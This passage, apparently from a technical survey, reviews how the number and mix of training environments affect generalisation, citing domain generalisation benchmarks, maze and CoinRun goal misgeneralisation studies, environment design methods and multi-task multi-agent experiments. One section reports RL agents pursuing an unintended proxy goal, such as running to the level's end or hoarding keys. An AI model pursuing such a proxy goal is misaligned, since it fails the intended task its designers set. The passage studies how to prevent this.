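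Some specialised methods now outperform pooled training. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports accuracies on PACS of 83.8% for pooled training, 81.1% for IRM, and 85.5% and 86.4% for two newer methods. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* improved average accuracy by 2.1 to 4.2 points on three of the datasets when the network that extracts image features was frozen. When the whole network was trained, the method scored 95.0% on the PACS photographs and pooled training scored 95.1%. The network had already learned from similar photographs, so there was little room for improvement.

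Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, ran a similar comparison for methods that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. They trained 7,402 networks and concluded that specialised methods offer only marginal improvements over pooling. That fits the results for sentiment analysis, where the best method led by one point. But in diagnosing motor faults under new operating conditions, the best method reached 78.2% and pooling 69.9%, while a network trained on the test conditions reached 99.9%. The ranking of methods also changed between tasks. One of the best methods for recognising actions in kitchen videos came last at diagnosing faults.

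These benchmarks mostly compare methods at a fixed number of environments, so they provide little evidence about the effect of n. One exception is a study by Dong and colleagues, which uses videos of actions performed by humans, animals and cartoon characters. The method that did best when trained on one of these groups averaged 63.6% on the others. When trained on two groups and tested on the third, it averaged 69.4%. The second group added videos as well as an environment, so the comparison does not separate the two effects.

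*Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) proves that pooled training is suboptimal when the right label for the same input differs between environments, and that a predictor can then do better by using information about which environment the input comes from. In most DomainBed datasets, the environments differ in the style of the images but not in what they show, which may be one reason pooling does so well there.

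### Unlimited levels of the wrong kind

A learner can train in many environments and still see too few that distinguish the intended goal from other goals. In CoinRun the coin is always at the far end, so an agent that runs to the end does as well as one that looks for the coin. Langosco and colleagues showed in 2022 that agents trained in games like this can pursue the wrong goal when the two goals require different behaviour. In a modified CoinRun, making 2% of training levels distinguish between the goals was enough to prevent this.

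Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied this percentage in three maze tasks, including smaller values. Their ordinary training method kept generating new levels, so the number of environments was effectively unlimited and only the mixture changed. Every test level was of the distinguishing kind, so the experiments tested performance under a changed distribution.

The first task is the earlier example of the mouse and the cheese in the corner. In the second, the cheese usually lies on a dish, and the agent may learn to look for the dish. In the third, the mouse collects keys and uses them to open chests, which give the reward. Ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so every key is useful. Distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, and an agent that has learned to value keys for their own sake wastes time collecting more than it needs.

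Ordinary training needed about 10% distinguishing levels in the corner and key tasks, and 1% in the dish task. Training for much longer made the agents only slightly more robust in the dish task. At 1%, the agents kept meeting levels that contradicted the wrong goal, but these levels contributed too little to the average return.

In the density-ratio bound, κ is 100 if the goals can be told apart in 1% of training levels and in all test levels. Adding more levels from the same mixture would not change κ.

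Training methods that search for high-regret levels mostly solved this by storing the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return and training on those more often. Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured the share of distinguishing levels that the agents trained on, and in nearly all cases it was well above the share in the underlying distribution. The exception was the key task when the method had to estimate the best possible return from the agent's own experience. Agents rarely open all three chests by chance, so the estimates were too low and the method overlooked the distinguishing levels.

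Failure was often partial. One test kept the walls and the mouse's starting point the same and moved the cheese to each of 122 positions. Agents trained with more distinguishing levels, or with more advanced search methods, found the cheese in a larger share of the positions. An average over test levels would not show in which positions agents still failed to find it.

The search itself can take a lot of resources. Li, Tio and Varakantham (2026), in *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning*, study how to choose training environments when only a limited number can be used. A teacher program measures the agent's performance on a fixed set of evaluation environments and uses the results to design the next training environment. Its reward is the agent's total improvement, minus a penalty if the improvement is uneven. They report that, in maze,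 walking and landing tasks, their method led to better performance in new environments than earlier methods did under the same limits.

They justify using a fixed evaluation set by dividing each environment parameter into intervals within which the agent's performance is nearly constant. Combinations of these intervals form the cells of a cover of the environment space, so the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of parameters. In practice, they evaluate the agent on a random sample of combinations, which may miss the cells where it does badly.

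### More tasks or more data per task

Hidaoui and colleagues compared the effects of more tasks, more data and larger networks on teams of agents that learn from recorded games. They used four simulated settings: warehouse robots, foraging, connecting points on a grid, and small battles. In each setting they trained on one to ten tasks and tested on tasks they had deliberately made different, for example in the number of agents or the size of the grid, so the test tasks were not new draws from the training distribution.

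Performance on the test tasks generally improved as the number of training tasks grew and then levelled off. The table shows the largest improvement over training on a single task, averaged over three learning methods.

| Setting | Training tasks available | Improvement on test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse robots | 8 | 5.4 times |
| Small battles | 5 | 3.2 times |
| Connecting points | 10 | 2.9 times |
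| Foraging | 5 | 1.3 times |

A large ratio can partly reflect a poor starting point. Even after training on all eight warehouse tasks, the best method reached only 62% of the return achieved by agents trained directly on the test tasks. In foraging, one of the three methods got worse when trained on more tasks, possibly because its data consisted largely of expert play.

In the warehouse, more recorded experience from the same tasks improved performance on those tasks, but performance on new tasks soon levelled off. The variance formula for a fixed predictor has the same pattern. Using only high-quality recordings also helped mainly on the training tasks.

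Sampling bounds cannot explain the improvement, however. With ten tasks, the 95% margin of error would be ±0.43 even for a single policy fixed in advance, and these tasks were not drawn at random. The nearest-environment bound fits better, because adding tasks can bring the nearest one closer but never move it further away. By the rough two-number measure that Hidaoui and colleagues use, this distance fell as they added tasks in all four settings. In the point-connecting game it soon stopped falling, because the first few tasks were already similar to the test tasks.

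The experiment does not fully separate the effect of variety from the effect of number, because each added task increased both. A cleaner test would compare, for example, five nearly identical warehouses with five very different ones, using the same total amount of data. If generalisation depends mainly on the distance to the nearest training environment, as the nearest-environment bound suggests, the five similar warehouses should help little more than one.

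Larger networks also helped. In the warehouse, increasing the size from 116,000 to 6.2 million weights improved performance on both training and test tasks. In the other three settings, the benefit stopped at smaller sizes. Earlier work with a single training task had found the smallest of these sizes best, so the benefit of a larger network seems to depend on having enough different training tasks. Yet a covering bound based on the number of weights would require roughly 50 times as many environments for the larger network to guarantee the same gap.
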